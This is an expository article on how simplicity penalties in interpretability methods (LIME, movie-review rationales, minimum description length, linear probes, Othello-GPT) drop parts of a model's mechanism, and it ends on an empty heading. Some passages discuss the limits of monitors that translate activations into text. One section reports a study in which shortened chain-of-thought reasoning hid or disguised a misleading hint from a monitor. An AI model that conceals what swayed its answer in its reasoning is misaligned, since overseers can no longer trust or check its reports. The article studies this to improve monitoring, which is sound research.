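# How simplicity penalties in explanation methods can favour short explanations over true ones

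## What a complexity penalty is and how it can leave out part of a mechanism

Interpretability research tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. An explanation might be a few highlighted words from the input, a diagram of connected components or a list of rules. Most methods for finding explanations favour small ones by using a complexity penalty, which is a term or a hard limit in the method's objective that makes larger explanations score worse. There are good reasons for the penalty, but because it counts against every part of an explanation, the method will sometimes leave out a part that the network uses.

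*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported in December that the AI company Anthropic runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. The company's interpretability team does not yet think these tools are reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. These monitors cannot flag what the translation leaves out.

### Mechanisms and how researchers test them

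A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. The input, such as a sentence, enters as lists of numbers. Each layer combines those numbers using weights set during training and passes new lists to the next layer, until the last layer produces an output, such as a probability for every possible next word. The numbers in between are the model's activations. Researchers can read every activation and weight exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to a physicist who can measure and move every atom at will and still does not understand the system.

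To understand a model's activations, researchers look for features, which are concepts or directions that the model itself represents. A direction is a fixed weighted mix of activations. A feature might stand for "this text is in French", for example. Many researchers train a second network to separate features because they think single neurons mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and argues that most neurons can be understood as they are.

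The mechanism behind a behaviour is the computation the model performs to produce it, including parts that matter only on rare or altered inputs. Suppose one component of a model adds up dates, and a second takes over only if the first fails. The second component is still part of the mechanism, even though it makes no visible difference on ordinary inputs.

Researchers usually test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means replacing its output with zero, an average or its value on another input, and checking whether the model's output changes. A large change means the component was contributing. No change is harder to interpret, because the component may be idle or a backup component may have compensated for its loss.

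Distortion is the measured difference between what an explanation predicts and what the model does on a chosen set of inputs. Faithfulness is how closely the explanation, run or read on its own, reproduces the model's outputs. Completeness is whether the explanation contains every part the model uses for the behaviour, including backups. An explanation of the date-adding model that mentions only the first component is perfectly faithful on ordinary inputs but incomplete. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a related distinction between behavioural faithfulness, where the outputs agree, and explanatory faithfulness, where the internal steps also agree. An explanation is shallow when it matches the model on the inputs examined but uses fewer or easier parts than the model does.

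Complete explanations are rare even for toy neural networks. The Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, trains tiny networks on tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) reports that the largest network the center's researchers had more or less fully understood had 32 parameters (single adjustable numbers), and that a substantial effort to understand one with 432 had failed. Language models have billions of parameters. Any explanation of one that a person can use will omit something, so it makes sense to ask what determines which parts a method leaves out.

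### The objective

Most of the methods share one form:

cost = distortion on a sample of inputs + λ × complexity

The method searches for the explanation with the lowest score. Complexity is a count, for example of words, rules, connections or active units. Whoever runs the method chooses λ (lambda), the amount each counted item adds to the score. A hard limit is the extreme version, in which complexity adds nothing up to some maximum and any explanation above that maximum is ruled out.

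An early and very explicit example is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. LIME explains one prediction at a time. It fits a small readable model, a surrogate, to the behaviour of the large one in the neighbourhood of a single input:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

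Here f is the model, x is the input, and G is a family of candidate surrogates, such as linear models. The function πₓ gives more weight to inputs close to x, L measures how badly the surrogate g imitates f on those inputs, and Ω(g) is the complexity of g, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. The formula has no separate λ, so any penalty per unit of complexity is included in Ω.

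To explain a text classifier's output on a document, LIME makes thousands of copies of the document with random words missing, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words remain. Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to zero for surrogates with up to K words and to infinity for longer ones. Trying every possible set of K words would take too long, so they first picked K words with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small weights to zero, and then refitted the weights. A word can therefore be left out of the explanation because of the cap or because of the shortcut in the search. An explanation can also fail because its vocabulary is wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of image patches can explain, however long.

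Some methods leave the penalty implicit. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewarded accurate rebuilding, with no explicit reward for readable or faithful descriptions. The text limits complexity because all the information used to rebuild the activation has to pass through it.

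An older tradition measures both terms in the same currency. The minimum description length principle ranks explanations by a two-part code:

L(explanation) + L(data given explanation)

The first term is the number of bits needed to state the explanation, and the second is the number needed to state the data given the explanation, which amounts to correcting the explanation's errors. When explaining a network, the data are the network's outputs. The λ is no longer needed because both terms are measured in bits. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the first term as a complexity penalty, where a longer description is justified only if it saves at least as many bits in the second term as it adds to the first. Hilton's group applies a related idea, adding the surprises inside an explanation to the surprise that remains about the model's accuracy.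 It counts a model as fully understood only when the total is no greater than the bits of optimisation that went into selecting the model.

Measuring complexity in bits is in some ways more objective than using a hand-picked λ, but someone still has to choose the code. Grünwald warns in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (2004) that the same hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another.

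### When omitting a part is cheaper

Adding a part to an explanation lowers distortion by some amount ΔD and raises complexity by some amount ΔC, so the total that the method minimizes changes by λΔC − ΔD. If the reduction in distortion, ΔD, is smaller than the added penalty, λΔC, the method omits the part, whether or not the model uses it.

Suppose a model follows one rule, plus an exception that applies to 3% of inputs. An explanation containing only the rule is wrong on that 3%, so its distortion is 0.03, while one that also includes the exception is never wrong. Complexity is the number of rules in the explanation.

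| λ per rule | Cost of the rule alone | Cost of rule and exception | The method picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.08 | 0 + 0.10 = 0.10 | the rule alone |
| 0.02 | 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05 | 0 + 0.04 = 0.04 | rule and exception |

The switch happens at λ = 0.03, the share of inputs the exception covers. An exception covering one input in a thousand would stay in the explanation only if λ were below 0.001. A penalty therefore removes rare behaviour first, which is a problem for anyone worried about behaviour that is both rare and dangerous.

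Whether the exception stays depends on the unit of complexity as much as on λ. If the exception counted as half a rule because it is shorter to write down, it would add 0.025 to the penalty at λ = 0.05 and reduce distortion by 0.03, so it would stay. Grünwald describes the same problem with codes, where the length of a description depends on the code chosen.

A complexity penalty excludes a redundant backup more readily than a rare exception. Once the explanation contains the main component, adding the backup removes no distortion, so the method omits it at every positive λ. Changing the test can fix this. If the researcher ablates the main component in a tenth of the trials, and the backup then produces the behaviour, omitting the backup adds 0.10 to the distortion, so the method keeps it even at λ = 0.05.

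In the two-part code, the amount of data also affects the comparison. If the model's answers are all yes or no and 3% of inputs are exceptions, marking the exceptions takes about 0.19 bits per input, or roughly 19 bits for 100 inputs and 194 bits for 1,000. If stating the exception as a rule takes 60 bits, the shortest code omits the rule for 100 inputs and includes it for 1,000. With a fixed λ on average distortion, more data doesn't fix the omission, because the average stays the same with ten times the data.

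An explanation can also miss part of a mechanism because of the sample or the search, rather than the penalty. A random sample of 20 inputs contains no instance of the 3% exception slightly more than half the time, and then no method can find it at any λ. In a search, two parts might remove 0.20 of distortion together but none separately. At λ = 0.05, adding both would increase the penalty by only 0.10, yet a search that tries one part at a time adds neither. If rerunning the method with a smaller λ brings the missing part back, the penalty was the cause.

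### Why limit complexity at all

Ribeiro and colleagues justified their cap by arguing that people can only read so much. If hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user can be expected to understand why the model made it, even if every weight is shown. The problem has grown since. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units, called latents, at a time. Researchers usually run an SAE on every token, or word fragment, and according to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), even a short transcript can then yield thousands to millions of feature activations to interpret.

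That update also describes an experiment that averaged a model's activations over each whole turn of a conversation and trained an SAE on the averages, which leaves far fewer active latents per turn. In one test, a model had wrongly named 95 as the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9. The strongest per-token latents concerned arithmetic and digits, while the strongest turn-level latent concerned wrong answers to number puzzles, which is surely what an auditor would want to know. Another model, acting as judge, picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time from the turn-level latents and 95% of the time from the per-token ones. But when asked which set described the turn more completely, it preferred the turn-level latents in 77% of comparisons. So the shorter list lost identifying detail but was often the better summary. Neither score measures whether the latents helped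 to produce the answer.

Statisticians penalize complexity to avoid overfitting. A polynomial of degree n − 1 can pass through any n points, but as Grünwald explains, such a curve typically does badly on new points from the same source because it has fitted the noise. An explanation of a network can also overfit. The extreme case is a lookup table that lists the model's output for each input in the sample. It has zero distortion on the sample but doesn't help with any other input. In a two-part code, the table doesn't shorten the description, because it is as long as the data it replaces.

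Some explanations could fit anything. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a 2018 experiment by Adebayo and colleagues on saliency maps, which are heat maps meant to show the parts of an image that drove a model's decision. Many of the maps came out nearly identical after the experimenters had reset all the model's weights. A control experiment exposed this problem, and a size limit would not have fixed it. But too much freedom in an explanation can lead to the same failure. There is a proof that, under certain assumptions, unrestricted mappings can match a network to any algorithm. Leavitt and Morcos also see a danger in explanations that are too simple. People find systems with thousands of dimensions hard to think about, so they are tempted to accept the behaviour of a single neuron as an account of the whole network.

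### Simple explanations and simple models

Sometimes an explanation is short because the model itself is simple. Training tends to favour easy solutions, which researchers call simplicity bias, and there is evidence that networks learn simple rules first. This bias affects the network itself, so no choice of λ can alter it. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat it as a question about how training shapes a model, and cite work in which the make-up of the training data determined whether models learned hierarchical rules or surface shortcuts. They also list simplicity among the marks of a good scientific theory, but by simplicity they mean few independent assumptions, which a count of words or connections measures only roughly.

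LIME's best-known demonstration shows how the two kinds of simplicity can be hard to separate. Ribeiro and colleagues had a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's short list for one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned something shallow, and a short explanation was enough to reveal it. But the list could not show that the classifier used only header words, because a cap of K words would have left out any other words it used.

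Determining whether a model is simple or its explanation has left something out requires inputs on which the two cases would give clearly different results. In the worked example, the one-rule explanation agrees with the model on 97% of ordinary inputs. If the model had no exception, they would agree on 100%, but a three-point gap is easy to attribute to noise. On a test set where half the inputs trigger the exception, agreement falls to 50%, compared with 100% for a model without the exception. But building that test set requires some idea of what the explanation might be missing.

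## Short rationales for movie-review classifications

A movie review is short enough to read in full, so anyone can see what an explanation of its classification has left out. The explanation is often a rationale, which is a subset of the review's words offered as the reason for the prediction. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, designed a system that picks the rationale first and predicts from it. One network, the generator, reads the whole text and marks each word as kept or dropped. A second network, the predictor, sees only the kept words and predicts the label. Training adjusts the two together to minimize

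cost(z, x, y) = ‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁‖z‖ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

Here x is the text, y is the correct rating, and zₜ is 1 if the generator keeps word t and 0 if it doesn't. The predictor's output from the kept words is enc(z, x), so the first term is the prediction error. The second term adds a penalty for each kept word. The third adds a penalty for each switch between kept and dropped words, which favours a few phrases over scattered words. The generator is trained without examples of which words a person would choose.

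Lei and colleagues assumed that a short selection of words is interpretable and focused on making it sufficient for prediction. When their system predicted the appearance rating in beer reviews, it kept 14% of the words, and 96% of those came from sentences that human annotators had marked as about appearance. So the system found the right topic, but it could still have dropped a word that reverses a sentence's meaning.

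The penalty on switches makes that more likely. In these experiments λ₂ was twice λ₁. Keeping a word next to one already kept adds λ₁ to the total penalty, while keeping a lone word among dropped words adds λ₁ + 2λ₂, or 5λ₁. An isolated "not" must therefore reduce the error five times as much as a word that extends a phrase to be kept.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, describe a model that kept 20% of a movie review and correctly predicted that the review was positive. But the model relied on "life-affirming" and had dropped the "not" before it. Shen and colleagues blame the missing "not" partly on the short length and partly on earlier methods choosing each word independently of the others. Their own system chooses words in context, and when they switched that feature off, its classification score on movie reviews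 fell from 0.90 to 0.83. A larger word budget alone might not have restored the "not".

A short rationale might help a person guess the model's answer, give the predictor enough information to classify the review, or contain the words that a model reading the full review relies on. Each of these needs its own test, because a rationale can do one without doing the others.

### Can people use a short rationale?

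Shen and colleagues built a system called LimitedInk that extracts a rationale of any chosen length, and trained five versions to keep 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of the text. They took 100 movie reviews that the model had classified correctly and extracted all five rationales from each. As a control, they also picked random words from each review, with the same number of words as the rationales and the same typical number of separate pieces.

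Crowd workers saw only the kept words, guessed whether the full review was positive or negative, and rated their confidence. Ellipses of random length filled the gaps to hide the review's length. The researchers divided 200 qualified workers into ten groups and arranged the tasks so that no one saw the same review twice, since a person who saw several versions could have pieced the review together. In the end, 110 workers took part and completed 1,169 of the 1,400 assignments, each covering five reviews.

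At 10% length, people guessed the model's label with an accuracy of 0.61 from the rationales and 0.63 from random words. The longer rationales did better than the controls. For negative reviews, people's F1 scores (which combine how many negative reviews they caught with how often a "negative" guess was right) were:

| Share of text shown | LimitedInk rationale | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.62 |
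| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 |

The shortest rationales, at 10%, were no better than random words, but there is little evidence that they were worse. The observed gap in accuracy is two percentage points, and the standard error on that difference is about three, because the completed assignments amount to roughly 580 guesses for each combination of length and method. Shen and colleagues report a significant difference (p = 0.02), but it concerns which labels people chose, not how often they were right.

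Understanding levelled off at around 40% of the text, whereas most earlier studies of this dataset had extracted 10% to 30%. The plateau is approximate, since scores on positive reviews still rose from 0.81 to 0.85 between 40% and 50%. The study covered one dataset and one extraction method, and it excluded every review the model misclassified, which is where users most need an explanation.

### Is a short rationale enough for the predictor?

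Short rationales can reduce accuracy. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier method that classified movie reviews with 84.0% accuracy from less than half the text, compared with 91.0% from the full text. But LimitedInk scored 0.90 using half the text, while a full-text model scored 0.91, so the earlier method probably caused most of that loss, rather than the missing words.

Even when accuracy is high, the rationale may explain nothing. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) gives a toy case in which the generator keeps only the first word of every negative text and only the last word of every positive one. The predictor can infer the label from the word's position, so it is always right. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) gives another version, in which the generator selects a comma for one class and a full stop for the other. The generator can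 do this because it processes the whole text, so it can predict the label and encode it in its selection. The length penalty favours such codes because one punctuation mark incurs a smaller penalty than the phrase that actually justifies the label.

Something similar happened with real beer reviews in an experiment in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. The generator received the label that a full-text classifier would predict, and could keep about eight words of each review. The predictor reached 87.0% accuracy using those words, compared with 87.1% from the full text. A separate predictor trained on the words left out reached 85.8%. Repetition within reviews may explain some of that accuracy, but one of the system's rationales consisted of ". looks", "no" and "no".

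The remedy was to add a third network that tries to predict the label from the dropped words, and to penalise the generator when that network succeeds. Accuracy from the dropped words fell to 73.6%, while accuracy from the rationale fell only to 85.3%. The length limit was the same both times, so it can't have been the only reason the dropped words predicted the label so well. The original objective had no term for the dropped words. Some length limit is still necessary, because without one the full review would count as a perfect rationale.

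Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) found in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that a predictor can learn false patterns even when the generator isn't trained to help it. They trained a generator to select 10% of each beer review but didn't reward it for accuracy, so its selections were essentially random. A predictor trained on these selections reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same selections, which suggests that they contained little sentiment. The first predictor did poorly on new reviews, so testing on held-out reviews would have revealed the problem. A code that the generator applied consistently would be harder to detect, because it would also work on new reviews.

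### Is it what a full-text model used?

The select-then-predict design can't show how a model uses a full review, because its predictor never sees one. Liu and colleagues describe the method as explaining how texts relate to labels in a dataset, not why a particular model gave its output. To study a full-text model, researchers have to train it first and then remove parts of its input.

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, used a procedure called input reduction, which repeatedly removes the least important word for as long as the model's prediction stays the same. One model had to answer "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a paragraph about Tesla. When the question was reduced to "did" and the paragraph left intact, the model gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People's scores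 fell from 81 to 32 when they were given reduced questions of this kind. When asked to choose between a reduced question and one with words removed at random, they were split almost evenly.

Feng and colleagues attribute the result to overconfidence, since the model was never trained to give low confidence on fragments. The result therefore doesn't show that the model uses only "did" when it has the full question. Another of their examples does bear on the full question. A paragraph said where two football teams had practised, and the question asked about the Broncos. When "Broncos" was removed, before any other word, the model's confidence in where its answer began rose from 0.90 to 0.92. So the model hardly depended on the one word that made the question answerable.

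The researchers then retrained the model to be uncertain about reduced questions. The average reduced question grew from 2.3 words to 5.0, while accuracy on normal questions stayed about the same. The reduction procedure had not changed, so the extreme shortness came at least partly from the model.

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found similar behaviour in image classifiers. They looked for sufficient input subsets. A sufficient input subset S is a minimal set of pixels for which

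f_c(x_S) ≥ τ

where f_c is the model's confidence in class c, x_S is the image with every pixel outside S masked, and τ is a chosen threshold. For small photographs in ten classes, with τ at 0.99, the average subset covered less than 5% of the image and looked like nonsense to a person. Carter and colleagues argue against making such subsets look more sensible, because the aim is to report what the model uses.

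One of their tests supports this view. A network classified images with 94.8% accuracy using only the 5% of pixels it had selected, but a second network with the same architecture reached only 25.8% on those pixels, so the subsets reveal something specific about the first network. Another test is less convincing. New classifiers trained on only the selected pixels lost little accuracy, which Carter and colleagues take to mean that the pixels contain real statistical signals. But the first network selected the pixels after processing the whole image, so their positions could encode the label, much as in the first-word, last-word code.

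A strange subset can be enough to produce the model's classification, but it rarely explains the classification completely, because a minimal set leaves out backups, such as a second pattern that would have been enough on its own.

### What written reasoning loses when it gets shorter

Several recent studies have measured how length affects the explanations language models write for their own answers. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, tested 75 models by inserting a random adjective or adverb into a question. If the inserted word changed the answer, a faithful explanation should mention that word. In one case, adding "greyish" before "building" moved a model from 99.8% confidence in one answer to 93.8% confidence in another, but the explanation didn't mention "greyish".

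The researchers asked the 41 instruction-following models for explanations ranging from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". Longer explanations tended to mention more of the words that had changed the answer, but also more of the words that hadn't. The choice of score determines which length looks better. If the score counts only mentions of words that mattered, a model can get full marks by repeating the whole question, so the score must also penalise irrelevant mentions. Measuring the correlation between whether a word mattered and whether the explanation mentioned it does this, but favours short explanations when few inserted words matter.

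Suppose a concise explanation mentions 30% of the inserted words that mattered and 5% of those that didn't, while a comprehensive one mentions 80% and 40%. If half of all insertions matter, the correlation between a word being mentioned and mattering is 0.33 for the concise explanation and 0.41 for the comprehensive one. On one of the datasets, however, only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer of a large Qwen model. At that rate the correlations are 0.13 and 0.10, so the concise explanation scores higher even though it omits 70% of the words that mattered.

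Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) made the most direct measurement in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They studied the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to keep it shorter on maths problems. To do this, they used a hard cap on length, a target length stated in the prompt, or a reward for being shorter than other attempts at the same problem.

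To measure faithfulness, they borrowed a test from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which had found that models' explanations do help to predict their behaviour. Another model predicts the first model's answer to a related question, with and without seeing its reasoning:

gain = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. Shortening the reasoning by about 70% lowered the gain from 38% to 21% in one model, but shortening it by 65% in another raised the gain from 30% to 33%. Changes in the gain correlated much more strongly with changes in the model's consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46).

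One model had based its diabetes predictions almost entirely on glucose level. After training, its explanation still named glucose as the main risk factor but was less accurate, because the model's answers no longer followed glucose reliably. On that task, the gain fell from 77% to 12%. Omission had a smaller effect. On questions where changing a detail changed the model's answer, the reasoning became less informative in 10 of the 15 settings, which lowered the predictors' scores by a further 3 to 8 points.

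Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested whether a monitor that reads only the reasoning can tell when something has swayed the answer. The monitor could still detect when a model was deferring to a user's views from reasoning up to 70% shorter. For medical questions, they added a misleading hint, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a particular wrong answer. Most of the trained models lost little on this test, but all three trained to the shortest target, 512 tokens, did much worse. The loss depended on how far training had cut the reasoning relative to the original model, not on its final length.

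The hint's influence became harder to see in different ways. In one model given the shortest target, the monitor judged that the reasoning ignored the hint in 40% of the responses that gave the hinted answer, up from 6% before training. In another, the reasoning often mentioned the hint but presented it as agreeing with a clinical argument, and such cases rose from 11% to 37%. Checking only whether the reasoning mentions the hint would miss these cases.

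## Limiting how complex a probe may be

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations, so unlike a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, it doesn't depend on what the model writes. To test whether a language model represents parts of speech, a researcher collects its activations for thousands of words, labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, and trains a probe to predict the labels, leaving the model itself unchanged. If the probe does well on new sentences, the researcher concludes that the model does represent them.

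That conclusion fails if the probe is powerful enough to compute the answer itself. A word's activations usually identify the word, so a large probe can learn from its training examples that "dog" tends to be a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve all the information in the input, an expressive enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them.

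Many researchers therefore use only linear probes, which compute one weighted sum of the activations for each label and pick the label with the highest sum. This strictly limits the probe's complexity, but a property will look absent if the model stores it in a form that can't be detected with a weighted sum.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018 that produces a vector for each word in its context, using 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tag 12. Grammar doesn't help to predict these tags. A probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then defined

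selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The hidden layer barely improved accuracy on real tags, but it let the probe memorise many more random ones. When Hewitt and Liang cut that layer from 1,000 units to 10, accuracy on random tags fell to 80.6%, while accuracy on real tags was still 97.2%. Limiting a probe's complexity therefore barely reduces its accuracy on parts of speech.

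In their second, harder task, the probe had to match each word to the one it depends on grammatically, such as a subject to its verb. The simplest probe here was bilinear, meaning it scored each pair of words using a single matrix of weights. In the control version, each vocabulary word randomly received one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

| Task | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
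|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges | Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

This time the simple bilinear probe scores 3.3 points lower than the probe with one hidden layer and 4.9 points lower than the probe with two. ELMo may encode some grammatical links in a form that a bilinear probe can't extract, or the larger probes may have learned some grammar themselves. Selectivity can't show which explanation is right, because a probe that can memorise may not have done so on the real task. Tuning narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The best-tuned bilinear probe reached 91.0%, while a two-layer probe with a smaller hidden layer reached 92.8% with a selectivity of 3.0.

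Control-task scores also depend on the model, although the task is meant to isolate what the probe learns alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, ran the same control on GPT-2 and on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Control accuracy fell from 48.8% on GPT-2 to 35.8% on the copy for a linear probe, and from 69.6% to 45.7% for a probe with a hidden layer. So the control score also reflects how easily the probe can identify words from the activations. Hewitt and Liang had noticed something similar between two layers of ELMo. The first gave slightly higher accuracy on real tags, but the second gave higher selectivity, perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first.

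The choice of measure can change which method looks best. Li, Cotterell and Sachan's method trained a prefix that prompts GPT-2 to output the tag itself. On the trained model, it had the lowest selectivity of the three methods they compared, at 19.8 points. On the random model, its accuracy on real tags was only 13.1%, while always guessing the most common tag scores 12.6%. By this second measure, it learned the least on its own of the three.

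### Measuring how hard the property is to learn

A probe's final accuracy doesn't show how many examples it needed. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, count the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Their measure uses the same idea as the two-part code, but one version, the online code, never sends the probe's weights.

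1. Alice has the activations and the labels, and Bob has only the activations. They agree on a type of probe, a training procedure and a random seed.
2. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels using a fixed code. With 45 possible tags, each label takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits. The dataset has 950,028 words, so this block takes roughly 5,200 bits.
3. Alice and Bob each train a probe on those labels. Because they follow the same procedure, they get identical probes.
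4. Alice encodes the next block using the probe's predictions. A correct tag to which the probe assigned a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one at 1/32 takes five.
5. Both retrain on all the labels sent so far, and Alice sends the next block. The blocks grow until the whole dataset has been sent.

In symbols, the length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | activations in block i + 1)

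where K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the size of the first block and pᵢ is the probe trained on blocks 1 to i. If the activations make the property easy to learn, the probe predicts well after a few blocks and the rest of the labels take few bits. Random tags take many more, because each word's tag has to be learned separately.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment using a probe with two hidden layers. Accuracy was misleading on ELMo's lowest layer, which holds word vectors without context, because the probe scored 93.7% on real tags and 96.3% on random ones. But the code length was 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. On the next layer, the code lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. Across ten sizes and shapes of probe, accuracy on the lowest layer was higher for the random tags in eight, while code length was shorter for the real tags in all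 ten.

Code length also separates trained models from untrained ones. In a second set of experiments, a probe identified parts of speech with 97.8% accuracy from a trained ELMo and 95.7% from a version with random weights above the word vectors. The online code was 192 kilobits long for the trained model and 294 kilobits for the version with random weights. But a long code may mean either that the model doesn't represent the property or that it represents it in a form that this type of probe is slow to learn.

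Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, object that description length depends on which probes the researcher treats as simple in advance, so a researcher could make almost any probe look simple. They prefer to report accuracy and complexity separately. They train many probes, plot each one's accuracy against its complexity, and keep those that no other probe beats on both, which form the Pareto frontier. The area under the frontier, which they call the Pareto hypervolume, summarises how well probes perform on a set of activations across all the levels of complexity tested.

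For linear probes, one of their measures of complexity is the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values of the weight matrix W and roughly measures its size. Each probe minimises

−Σ log p(correct label | activations) + λ‖W‖∗

and changing λ traces out the frontier. Another measure is how well the probe can memorise shuffled labels.

Either end of the frontier between accuracy and simplicity can be exploited. If only accuracy counts, the best strategy is to build the best possible part-of-speech tagger. Its score then depends on how much the sentence reveals, since the activations carry nearly all of that information. If only simplicity counts, a one-hot encoding wins. It represents each word as a long list of zeros with a single 1 marking which word it is, and contains no context. But word identity is the best single clue to a part of speech, and the encoding gives it to the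 probe directly. By this standard, the encoding ranks above BERT, a language model trained on billions of words, as a source of grammatical information.

Even on the full frontier, fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context, sometimes beat BERT at part-of-speech tagging. Pimentel and colleagues blamed the task, because a word's identity usually determines its tag. When they switched to parsing whole sentences, models that use context did far better than those that don't. Adjusting λ would not have fixed the odd ranking, because the complexity measure hadn't caused it.

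### The board inside Othello-GPT

In the game Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip each other's discs by surrounding them. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of squares, such as "A4", with no description of the board. It learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of 0.01%. To test whether the model represented the state of the board, the researchers trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty.

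Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares for the trained network, not much better than the roughly 27% for a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer had an error rate as low as 1.7% on the trained network but at least 25% on the random one, which shows that they couldn't reconstruct the board from just any activations that contained the moves.

A reader who trusted only linear probes would have concluded that Othello-GPT had no proper board and perhaps relied on surface patterns in the move lists, whereas the nonlinear probes suggested a board of black and white discs, stored in a complicated form. Li and colleagues supported the existence of this board by editing activations until the probe's output showed that one square had changed colour. The model's predicted moves then mostly matched the altered board.

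In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), because the model predicts moves for both players in turn. Linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75.0% with black and white labels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracy, 99.5%, in the later layers.

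A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is about to move, or if it is "yours" and white is about to move. This is an exclusive-or, which no weighted sum of the two facts can compute. A probe with a hidden layer can compute it, so the nonlinear probe was probably converting "mine" and "yours" into colours itself. The linear probe's score fits this account. About 53% of squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colours of the discs would score about 76%.

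With the black and white labels, a nonlinear probe recovered the board but a linear one did not, which suggests that the linear restriction had hidden it. A linear probe also recovered the board once the labels were changed, so what counts as simple depends on the labels used. Nanda and colleagues call the original choice of labels an example of "projecting our preconceptions" onto the model. The nonlinear probe correctly showed that the model represents the board, but the linear probe with the new labels better describes how the model stores it.

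The linear account also allowed a simpler intervention. Adding a "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations changed the predicted moves as intended. This left an average of 0.10 errors per position, compared with 0.12 for the earlier method, which adjusted activations step by step, and 2.72 with no intervention.

However, in the second half of a game, the model often had all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the full board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that, once most squares are full, the model may find moves by a shortcut, without using the whole board. Editing the model's internal board still changed its moves late in the game, so it may use both routes. An accurate probe can reveal what the model represents and still miss another way it reaches the same output.

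### What happens without a limit

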